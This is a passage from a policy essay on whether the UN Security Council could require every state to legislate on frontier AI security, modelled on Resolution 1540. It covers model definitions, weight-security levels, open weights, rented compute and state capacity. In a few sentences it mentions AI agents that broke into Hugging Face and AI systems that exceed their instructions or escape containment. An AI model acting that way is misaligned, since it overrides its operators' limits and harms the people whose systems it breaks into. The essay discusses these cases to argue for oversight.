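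The other difficulty is Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. It is debatable whether an order to pass a statute is an enforcement measure when the states receiving it have done nothing wrong.

Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes Resolution 1540 manifestly *ultra vires*, or beyond the Security Council's powers. His conclusion is cautious, and he leaves open whether such resolutions are effective and legitimate.

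Other writers' views of Security Council legislation range from welcoming to hostile. Paul Szasz, in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), thought legislation was a useful new tool if the Council used it prudently, because ordinary treaty-making had fallen behind the world's needs. Stefan Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), accepted that the Council could legislate, within limits. Wang denies that the Council has acquired legislative powers and thinks changes in world politics have made any expansion of them impossible.

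Wang nevertheless holds that the existing resolutions bind states, as acts of *détournement de pouvoir*. In French administrative law, this term means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law granted it for. It is an odd basis for a binding rule, because a French court can annul an act on this ground, but no international court routinely annuls Council decisions. None of these writers gives a state much support for ignoring Resolution 1540. Their disagreement matters mostly for whether the Council should adopt more resolutions like it.

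The practical case for doing it again is that the alternatives leave gaps. In 2003 investigators exposed a private network, led by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, that supplied nuclear technology. The weapons treaties dealt mainly with states, and Ahlström thought that attempts to amend them could stall in long negotiations. Informal groups of exporting states could change their guidelines quickly but had few members. AI governance in 2026 has much the same gaps, with a treaty that is moving slowly and some faster rules that apply in only a few places.

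The case against using a Council decision is partly about democracy. A government that joins a treaty normally takes it to parliament, where members can ask what it will cost and who will pay. A Council decision skips that stage, but parliament must still pass the law needed to carry it out. Legislators who had no say in the duty may well pass a short law and forget about it, so the lack of consent is a practical problem as well as a moral one.

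### How far Article 25 reaches

Article 25 obliges states to carry out only the Council's decisions, so whether a resolution is binding can depend on its verbs. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan. Wang notes that the United States, which had abstained, called the resolution non-binding, while China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen said it was binding. An AI resolution would need to use "decides" and "shall" to avoid that argument.

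Article 25 also contains the ambiguous words "in accordance with the present Charter", which could mean that states must obey the Council only when it acts within its powers. Ahlström reports that some lawyers reject this reading because it would let each government judge for itself which decisions to follow. Their worry is reasonable, but governments already do this when they quietly fail to comply. Ahlström judges whether states have accepted a resolution of doubtful legality mainly by how far they implement it.

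Where Article 25 applies, it binds all 193 UN members, leaving out only a few entities such as the Holy See. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. A host state, which houses large data centres but trains no frontier models of its own, could not cite a promise of non-interference in an investment treaty as grounds for refusing to inspect those data centres.

The legal argument for an AI resolution is therefore reasonably good. Its weakest premise is that the Council may legislate, and the Council has already acted on that premise more than once. This doesn't establish that its members would do so for AI, but the history of Resolution 1540 gives some idea of what that would take.

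### How Resolution 1540 passed

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution calling on all UN members to criminalise the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. The United States negotiated first with the other four permanent members. According to Ahlström, negotiating in such a small group caused some consternation among the other states, and the Council held an open meeting at the request of some members on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote.

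At that meeting, most delegations agreed that the substance was important, but most also expressed reservations about the procedure, in which the Council would be legislating for the rest of the UN. Wang cites statements by Algeria, Pakistan, India, Switzerland, Iran, Egypt, Mexico, South Korea and Nepal in connection with the debate, and India also wrote to the Council's president the day before the vote.

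Wang finds that the United States, Russia, France and China largely ignored the question of the Council's mandate, while the United Kingdom denied that the resolution was legislation and described it as a "cooperative approach" to strengthening treaties. A resolution that requires every state to pass particular laws is legislation in any ordinary sense, so the British denial suggests discomfort with the word.

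China had objected to an explicit reference to interdicting shipments, and the sponsors dropped it from the draft. The final text calls only for cooperative action against trafficking. Other parts also seem to respond to the doubters, including the paragraph protecting existing treaties, the paragraph on assistance and the two-year limit on the 1540 Committee's first mandate. After seven months of negotiation, all fifteen members voted in favour, including Algeria and Pakistan.

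These concessions softened the provisions around the duty but left the duty itself intact. Keeping it was easier because the resolution required little sacrifice from the permanent members. All five had recognised nuclear arsenals and shared an interest in keeping such weapons from private groups. By contrast, a duty to secure frontier AI would fall most heavily on private companies in the United States and China, and both governments regard these companies as national assets.

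The Council has legislated since then, for instance on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014 and 2017. But Wang argues that the Council has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade because it learned from Resolution 1540. Terrorism may be the exception because no government defends it openly.

### Treaty, custom and market access

Governments that dislike Council lawmaking have three other ways to spread rules on AI.

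| Route | Speed | Consent needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Seventeen days after the attacks for Resolution 1373, seven months for Resolution 1540 | Nine Council members, with no permanent member voting against | All UN members |
| Treaty open to all | Usually years | Every state that joins | Only the states that join |
| Customary law | Usually slow and hard to date | General acceptance by states, often shown by silence | Nearly all states, but with vague duties |
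| Standards backed by market access | As fast as one legislature | Only the states that set the standards | Companies that want those customers |

A treaty avoids the complaint about consent because it binds only the states that join, and it can require them to pass laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its parties to enact penal laws against individuals who acquire or use chemical weapons. But after years of negotiation, it opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force only in April 1997. The Council of Europe's AI convention had only one ratification more than two years after it opened for signature.

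Waiting for reluctant states causes most of the delay in a treaty. A treaty on training frontier models could work without most of those states if the United States and China joined, but a treaty against stolen models could not.

Customary law can bind states that have signed no treaty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that knows a group on its soil is attacking foreign hospitals with a stolen model therefore probably already has a duty to try to stop it. This is the closest existing law comes to a universal duty on AI, but it doesn't specify what statute to pass or how to guard a data centre before an attack. A more specific custom would need widespread practice, and it would not bind a state that persistently objected while it was forming.

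Requiring companies to meet standards before they can sell in a market is the quickest route, since the EU did not need Chinese or American votes to pass its AI Act. But these standards do not bind other governments.

These routes can also be combined. Much of Resolution 1373 repeated a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force. For AI, states could negotiate a security text openly, and the Council could then make its core provisions binding on every state. This would be somewhat slower, but it would partly answer the 2004 objection because governments outside the Council would have helped write the rules. It looks like the most defensible way for the Council to act, though any of the five permanent members could still veto it.

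### What governments have told the Council

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 under a British presidency. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against its use to censor or repress people. The United States convened a second meeting in December 2024, South Korea a third in September 2025 and France another in September 2026. Latvia convened a debate on new technology and conflict on 24 November 2026.

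These meetings have led to few decisions. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by a group that follows the Council's work, describes members as divided over what, if anything, the Council should do about AI. Some want it to anticipate threats, while others prefer the General Assembly and specialised forums. In October 2024 the Council agreed on a Swiss-drafted statement that it would consider scientific advances more systematically. On 31 December 2025 four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI, in which they took no direct position on AI governance, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

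Even the technology wording in a statement about terrorism reportedly led to tense talks among Security Council members in September 2026, before a meeting to mark 25 years since the 2001 attacks (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). On 18 November an informal Council expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time, according to Global Issues' coverage of the November debate. The group could help members learn a common vocabulary, but it cannot bind anybody.

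The American position has changed most. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told the Council that members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Nine months later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

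The next day Kratsios again opposed a global regulator. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. His proposal is close to the capacity-building part of a universal duty, but it would not oblige any state to act. A national law adopted voluntarily in every country would be consistent with his principle, but a Chapter VII order to adopt one would almost certainly violate it.

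China is friendlier to the UN, but it isn't clear that it would support a Council order. In September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Two months later he asked states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology, and to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He presumably had American export controls in mind, but his objection to barriers also fits badly with a security resolution that would require states to restrict who can obtain a model.

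Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said in December 2024 that the Council was "far from being unanimous" about the threats from AI, and accused the United States of imposing rules on others while exempting itself. Russia could be accused of the same, but the criticism still matters because the United States has three-quarters of the large-scale compute.

Britain and France sound the most willing. France's foreign minister called in September for an international framework to regulate AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted rigorous testing of frontier models and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He linked this to Britain's G20 presidency next year, but did not ask for a binding resolution.

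The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has come closest to describing what a universal rule might contain. On 24 November he asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight. But Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he directed states to the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, where cooperation is voluntary. He emphasised three security risks (AI in war, the spread of falsehoods and an uncontrolled race to build AI) but not the theft of a frontier model.

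Many developing countries want stronger rules, but often ones that would bind others. In the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a summary of the September 2025 debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding such power. Algeria's foreign minister complained that Africa had 18% of the world's people and 1% of its data storage and processing capacity. These governments asked for restraint by the United States, China and a few large companies, whereas a duty like the one in Resolution 1540 would give them new work at home. India's position is closer to the security case. At the November debate it called misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse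 In Conflicts* (2026), but it also warned against deepening existing inequalities.

The United States and China, the two main developer states, had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September 2026. The following day the United States announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the next exchange due by November. The dialogue is useful for preventing misunderstandings between the two powers, and they could also use it to settle the terms of a resolution, much as the permanent members did before 2004. But it creates no obligations for other states, and it gives both governments a reason to say that the most urgent work is already under way without the UN.

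### What the veto protects

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes, and on anything but procedure a permanent member can defeat it by voting against it, though not by abstaining. The United States or China could therefore block an AI resolution alone. The veto would protect them even if unused, because a sponsor who wants the resolution to pass will remove whatever they cannot accept before the vote.

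Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity whose activity no state has lawfully authorised. If drafters copied that definition into an AI resolution, it would cover a thief in a small country or an unlicensed start-up, but probably not a company that trained a dangerous model under a government licence. The duty would look universal but would leave out the companies most able to build such a model.

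After adoption, the Council would need another vote to condemn or sanction a state for weak AI laws, and a permanent member could veto any measure against itself or a friendly state. A host state with neither a veto nor a permanent member willing to use one on its behalf would have no equivalent defence.

Rivalry between great powers has already blocked attempts to set general rules for weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution by the United States and Japan on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. A Russian draft on weapons in space failed the following month for lack of votes. Both sides claimed to want a safer outer space, but each thought the other's draft would restrict it rather than its rival.

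A frightening enough AI incident could change the votes quickly, as the attacks of 2001 did, but shared danger does not always have that effect. The Secretary-General called for a global ceasefire in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Council did not endorse it until July, largely because the United States and China were quarrelling about the World Health Organization. An AI disaster that began in an American or Chinese laboratory might well divide them similarly, since each would be under pressure to blame the other.

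A single permanent member can also use its veto to keep a rule in force against the wishes of every other state, because the Council can repeal a resolution with no end date only by another vote. A small state that could not carry out an AI duty might never get it removed, while the developer states could have shaped the duty before agreeing to it.

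## What the duty would require for frontier AI

If the permanent members agreed to a resolution, its drafters would have to decide what it controls. Resolution 1540 is of limited help here, because no private group may lawfully own a nerve-agent bomb, whereas private companies lawfully own most frontier models.

Nobody appears to have published a draft of a frontier AI equivalent to Resolution 1540, so any such version is an inference from the 2004 text. The nearest proposals all differ from that model. Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, suggested that the main military users of AI declare that humans will stay responsible for decisions, and that a Security Council resolution then endorse those declarations. That resolution would not order any state to pass a law. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, considers how Resolution 1540 might develop, but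 the paper is about military AI and weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours binding rules, but its strongest precedents are the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, not an order from the Council.

### What the existing resolution already covers

Part of the duty needs no new resolution, because the existing ban on private biological weapons applies whether or not a group uses AI. The ban also covers people who assist a group seeking these weapons, so it should apply to someone who knowingly sells such a group a model with its safeguards removed.

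The resolution may even cover model weights, since the "related materials" it controls include technology on a national control list. If a government listed the weights of a model that gives serious help with designing pathogens, it would struggle to deny that paragraph 3 obliges it to secure the weights, account for them and license their export. But a state that leaves the model off its list probably has no such duty.

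The 2004 text cannot be read to cover a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking. Mythos, which alarmed Washington by finding software vulnerabilities, would fall outside it, and so would the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Controls on those systems would require new law.

Negotiators have been reluctant to add AI to the older weapons agreements. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) report in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that negotiators removed all language on AI from the draft text at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference still failed to agree on a final document.

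### Translating the duties

| Part of Resolution 1540 | A possible version for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | Offences of stealing weights, knowingly holding or selling stolen weights, and training above a set scale without permission |
| Physical protection | Security standards for anyone who holds unpublished frontier weights |
| Accounting | A register of large chip clusters, and logs of who opens or copies weights |
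| Border controls and policing | Customs checks for smuggled chips, and police powers over servers |
| Export and transit controls | Licences for chips, chipmaking equipment and unpublished weights, and perhaps for remote access |

The prohibition needs the most rewriting, because a law that forbade every private group to possess a frontier model would shut down the AI companies. An AI version would have to forbid particular conduct, such as theft, or possession without permission. A rule based on permission requires an office that can grant it, which most states lack. A state with no developers could easily do without one by banning large training runs outright and amending the law if a company ever asked.

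Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, was also written for cases where somebody wants a weapon, so it has no equivalent provision for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The law would have to require whoever runs such a system to contain it and to report when containment fails. Bengio asked the Security Council in September for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked at the same meeting for rapid systems to report and classify incidents. Resolution 1540 does not require states to report thefts or accidents, so a duty to report incidents would be new.

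Accounting for nuclear material can reveal theft because the stolen material is missing from the store. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A state can require developers to log every access to the weights, but an inventory is useful only for chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed model for such a count in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would require each party to register every cluster with more capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties would have 120 days to record the chips' location, type and number, and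 would then update the register every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that below 100 it may become quite difficult. A duty on every state might therefore start with a threshold much higher than sixteen chips. That would leave small clusters unmonitored, but it seems better than requiring governments to keep a register they can complete only by guessing.

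Governments already know how to license chip exports. Scher and colleagues would normally approve sales of chips between parties but would treat chipmaking equipment more strictly, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can keep making new ones. Model weights are harder to license because they can be sent abroad over the internet. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the largest closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. Its June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable controlled who could use the models, regardless of where the weights were stored. An AI resolution would have to specify whether "export" includes giving a foreigner access to a model that never leaves the country.

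The licences would apply to the same chips that developing countries are asking for. The preamble to Resolution 1540 affirms that preventing proliferation should not hamper cooperation in technology for peaceful purposes (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Those countries would probably want the same assurance in the operative paragraphs of an AI resolution, where it would count for more than in the preamble.

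### Compute, capability or a list of names

All of these duties depend on a definition of the models they cover. Shaw and colleagues argue that AI fits poorly with treaties that limit things states can define and monitor, because its most important effects may come through the systems it changes. A drafter still has to choose a definition, and the realistic options are to base it on the amount of computing used in training, the results of tests, or a list of named models.

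Training compute is the easiest measure to put in a statute. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's S.B. 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ and require approval above 10²². Any parliament could copy one of these numbers. Compute also gives warning before a model exists, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

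But the number goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²², in four years. On their assumptions, sixteen H100 chips would need about two years for the first run and, by the same arithmetic, nine days for the second. Progress is sometimes more sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

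A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate over time, covering more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and missing dangerous ones that developers trained efficiently. Scher and colleagues try to keep a fixed threshold workable by also restricting research into better algorithms, a far more intrusive duty than counting chips. Even that would not address reasoning models, which, as Daley notes, can gain new capabilities by using more computing while they answer, without another training run. He thinks monitoring training compute is defensible in the near term, but not using it as a permanent proxy for capability.

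Capability tests measure the danger more directly. A resolution could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and that wording would still make sense in ten years. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits of this kind, but they say that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. A thief may therefore steal the weights before testers have a result. The result can also change even if the model doesn't. Shaw and colleagues think the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions people let it influence. A model that fails a hacking test this year might pass next year with better tools, so any certificate that a model is harmless would need to expire after a set period.

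In practice, the United States has used a list of named models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counts two interventions in the summer of 2026, one over Fable and Mythos and the other over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials who could not test a model can still apply a list, and the Security Council has experience with this method because one of its committees has long kept a list of terrorists. But a list goes out of date faster than either alternative. It misses each new model until someone adds it, and a thief can slightly retrain a stolen model so that its file no longer matches the original. The Council's sanctions committees also decide by consensus, so if such a committee kept the list, the United States or China could block the listing of its own companies' models.

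The definitions would work better together. Developer states could use compute to decide which training runs to watch and tests to decide which finished models are dangerous, and every other state could enforce the resulting list. The states with the expertise would then make the hard technical judgements. But most governments would be enforcing a list they had little part in writing, which is close to what they complained of in 2004.

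### How well the weights must be guarded

Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" physical protection. For model weights, drafters could be more exact, because the US research organisation RAND has graded the problem. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), mapped 38 ways of attacking weights and set out five security levels. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that the defences could probably stop:

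1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a dishonest employee;
4. the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions;
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

By 2026 most of the new work concerned the fifth level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for AI data centres that could "plausibly thwart" such operations, though nobody can promise to keep out an agency whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) adds that this level must cover physical sites, insiders and supply chains as well as networks. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme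 to bring the United States to this level, which suggests that even the country with the most frontier developers has not reached it.

A duty modelled on Resolution 1540 could start lower. Its purpose would be to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, and the strongest of these are the attackers at level 3. Level 3 therefore looks like the right legal minimum for every state, with higher levels for developers whose models foreign governments would most like to steal. It would be wise to define the minimum by the attackers it must stop and leave the list of locks and software to a technical annex. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced adversaries increasingly capable, so measures that stop a criminal gang in 2026 may not stop the same gang in 2028.

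In most countries the duty would require almost nothing at first, because nobody there holds unpublished frontier model weights. It would require more once a developer installed a copy of its model in a local data centre to serve nearby customers. That copy is as valuable to a thief as the one at headquarters, so weak security at the data centre can defeat even the best security in the developer's home state.

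Guarding the weights does not protect the techniques and know-how behind better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these insights, with 44 ways of attack and another five levels. The insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a short conversation. A universal duty should probably leave them out, because a law against passing on ideas would be easy to abuse and very hard to enforce.

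Security measures against outsiders also do not contain the model itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) separates the security of chips and of information, including weights, from what it calls AI security, meaning safeguards that keep models controllable and reliable. The Hugging Face breach was a failure of AI security, and a resolution that copied only the clauses on guarding and exporting materials would not have addressed it.

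### Proposals from researchers and companies

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require much more than securing models. Each party would have to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction, which would oblige it to legislate. The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about three times as many. For every run between a lower threshold and that limit, inspectors from the United States and China would have to be physically present and give written approval.

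The lower threshold is about what sixteen H100 chips can compute in a week. A university in Nairobi that wanted to run them for two weeks would need approval from the United States and China, which the General Assembly seems very unlikely to welcome. The treaty would cut off the supply of AI chips to states that stayed out, to press them to join. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. However, the register and the notices of transfer do not depend on the rest of the plan, so a resolution could include them without requiring a halt.

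Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something closer to a duty to legislate in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. A state would pass if its regulation met common standards, and other states would restrict trade in AI products and components with any state that failed. This would provide an outside judgement on whether a country's rules are adequate, which Resolution 1540 lacks. But a government too poor to employ inspectors could fail and lose trade as a result, so the scheme would need to include help for such governments.

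The heads of three AI companies published plans in 2026, and Axios compares each plan to an existing oversight body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. The agency would have the power to block model releases as soon as it was established. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Industry would fund it and the federal government would supervise it. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling in the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

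Of the three plans, Altman's is aimed most directly at other governments. In February he told a summit in India that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). At a G7 lunch in June, executives discussed an international forum, which Chris Lehane of OpenAI described as a way for "different democratic countries" to work together (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). By July Altman was proposing a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presents the laws of California, New York and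 Illinois as groundwork for such a framework.

Altman's forum resembles the certification scheme of 2023, except that one country would lead it and the reward would be access to frontier models. That reward might persuade a government that wants the technology. It would have little effect in states that the forum excludes or that don't want to join, and a thief could rent a server in any of them.

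By the autumn, the plan modelled on FINRA had advanced furthest. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, had accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint is fair to raise against any rule whose drafters already employ the staff needed to comply with it.

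Others accept the companies' offer with conditions. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) would add governments and civil society to the process. Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, thinks Altman's forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but wants an international AI agency so that a few companies or powerful states do not make the decisions. None of these proposals would oblige a state that did not join to pass a law. They could still supply the technical content of a universal duty, especially the tests and security standards, which the Council has no means of writing.

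### Weights that anyone can download

Since nobody can take back published weights, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) concludes that the effort has to go into prevention. A government might prohibit open release of models that pose credible national security risks, or require the developer to make a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptably low. One of the better reasons to bind every state is that if one country permits a release, people everywhere can get the weights.

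The rule would come too late for models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of these have open weights. They accept that people will keep using these models and would limit only further training, to 10²³ operations. On their assumptions, sixteen unregistered H100 chips could reach that limit in about ten weeks. Removing a model's safeguards generally takes far less computation, so the limit would prevent large improvements to existing models but not their misuse.

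*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption, which spread as software despite export controls, rather than to uranium centrifuges. It proposes moving control to the hardware and requiring several governments to agree before anyone activates a restriction, since a single government might use control over chips for censorship. Hardware controls could help with future chips, but they would do little about a small open model running on a computer bought years ago.

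A workable duty would keep it legal to possess weights that a developer has lawfully published, require states to punish harmful uses of them, and apply the release rule only to new models. If possession were a crime, every student with a downloaded model would be an offender. Police could not enforce such a law evenly, and some governments would be willing to use it against their critics.

### Chips rented from abroad

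Suppose a company in a country with no large data centre rents chips in a host state and trains a model there. Resolution 1540's export controls fit this case badly, because only instructions and, at the end, the trained model cross the border. It makes more sense to put the main duty on the host state, which can inspect the data centre. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring applies to the chips no matter who rents them, and parties could go further and refuse to rent to customers in states outside the agreement.

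The host state would have to make its cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs. Daley sketches a similar arrangement between the United States and China, in which national law would require laboratories and cloud providers to produce records that reveal tampering. He warns that the same records could expose commercial secrets or a state's military computing, and that governments will withhold information for fear of this. Both the developer and its government would press a small host state to do the same.

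A customer could also split a run among several countries. If three countries each hosted a third of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, each would host 4 × 10²³, and a rule with a single threshold of 10²⁴ would catch none of them. The superintelligence draft's lower threshold of 10²² would catch all three, and the customer would need at least 120 host countries to stay under it. Someone would still have to add up the reports, so the host countries would need a common office or at least a common form.

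These controls are much weaker if the customer rents chips to run a model it has stolen. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of connections between chips, which helps inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use. Running a stolen model counts as ordinary use, so it would pass inspection.

### A stolen file on an ordinary server

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a drive from an electronics shop. The server that holds it doesn't need AI chips and wouldn't appear on any register. An inspector who opened the file could not tell how much computing was used to train the model, or even that the file was a model if a thief had encrypted it.

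The thief needs AI chips only to run the model, and perhaps too few to attract attention. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires registration only for clusters larger than sixteen H100 chips, which they say have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A terabyte model would therefore fit on a cluster small enough to go unregistered. They say the threshold might have to be lowered to eight chips, which would make this harder but would also give every state many more machines to find.

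A definition of a frontier model does not help a state act against stolen weights until someone reports where the file is. That report will usually come from the developer or its government, abroad. The host state then needs an offence that covers knowingly holding stolen weights, a power to make the hosting company preserve the evidence and cut off access, and an official who answers calls from the developer's government. It would be unreasonable to hold the state in breach because a hosting company did not know what one customer had stored, but reasonable to do so if the state received the server's address and did nothing for a week.

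Most governments could draft that law without being able to test a model or inspect a data centre. The hard part would be acting quickly enough, since a thief can copy a terabyte to another country in hours, and a court order that arrives the next morning may be too late.

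## Which states need which capacities

Getting a stolen model taken offline overnight and testing a frontier model call for quite different staff, so "capacity" is too broad a word for deciding what to ask of each state. It covers at least six functions that differ greatly in cost:

- Drafting law takes a few lawyers a few months, or less if they have a good text to copy.
- Licensing takes an office that can grant or refuse permission, for example to export chips, and that keeps its records for years.
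- Inspecting data centres takes engineers who can check the chips in a building against a register, and a legal power to enter.
- Testing models takes researchers, compute and access to the model, which only its developer can give if the weights are unpublished.
- Investigating incidents takes people who can preserve the contents of a server and trace who used it, often with help from abroad.
- Prosecuting takes a prosecutor and a judge who understand the evidence well enough to reach a verdict.

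Testing is the scarcest of these capacities. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts ten member governments in the international network of AI testing bodies. A few governments outside the network also have institutes, but the total is a small fraction of the UN's 193 members. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. It has nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations, because five large developers agreed to give it access to their models before release. Rasser adds that most of its allied counterparts lack the model access, compute and security-cleared staff for such reviews.

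If a resolution required every state to test frontier models, nearly all of them would therefore have to do work that the United States does with 30 people and the developers' permission. Whether a state needs the other five functions depends on what could happen in its territory, which depends on compute.

### Where the compute is

Most countries have no large AI data centre to inspect. In 2025 Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu published a census of nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Only 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Of those countries, 24 had the infrastructure to train models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running finished models. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa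 was the only one in Africa.

That leaves about 160 countries with none. But the census did not cover private data centres, university clusters or the rest of the cloud market, so some of the 160 will have a few dozen AI chips.

The chips are even more concentrated than the data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, with the remaining 18% spread across the rest of the world. These shares may change. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the American lead as fragile and notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers.

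AI compute is easier to inspect when it is concentrated at a few sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and a few dozen trained inspectors could probably visit all of them in a year. The other 56% is harder to inspect because nobody has a complete list of where it is.

### The case for binding every state

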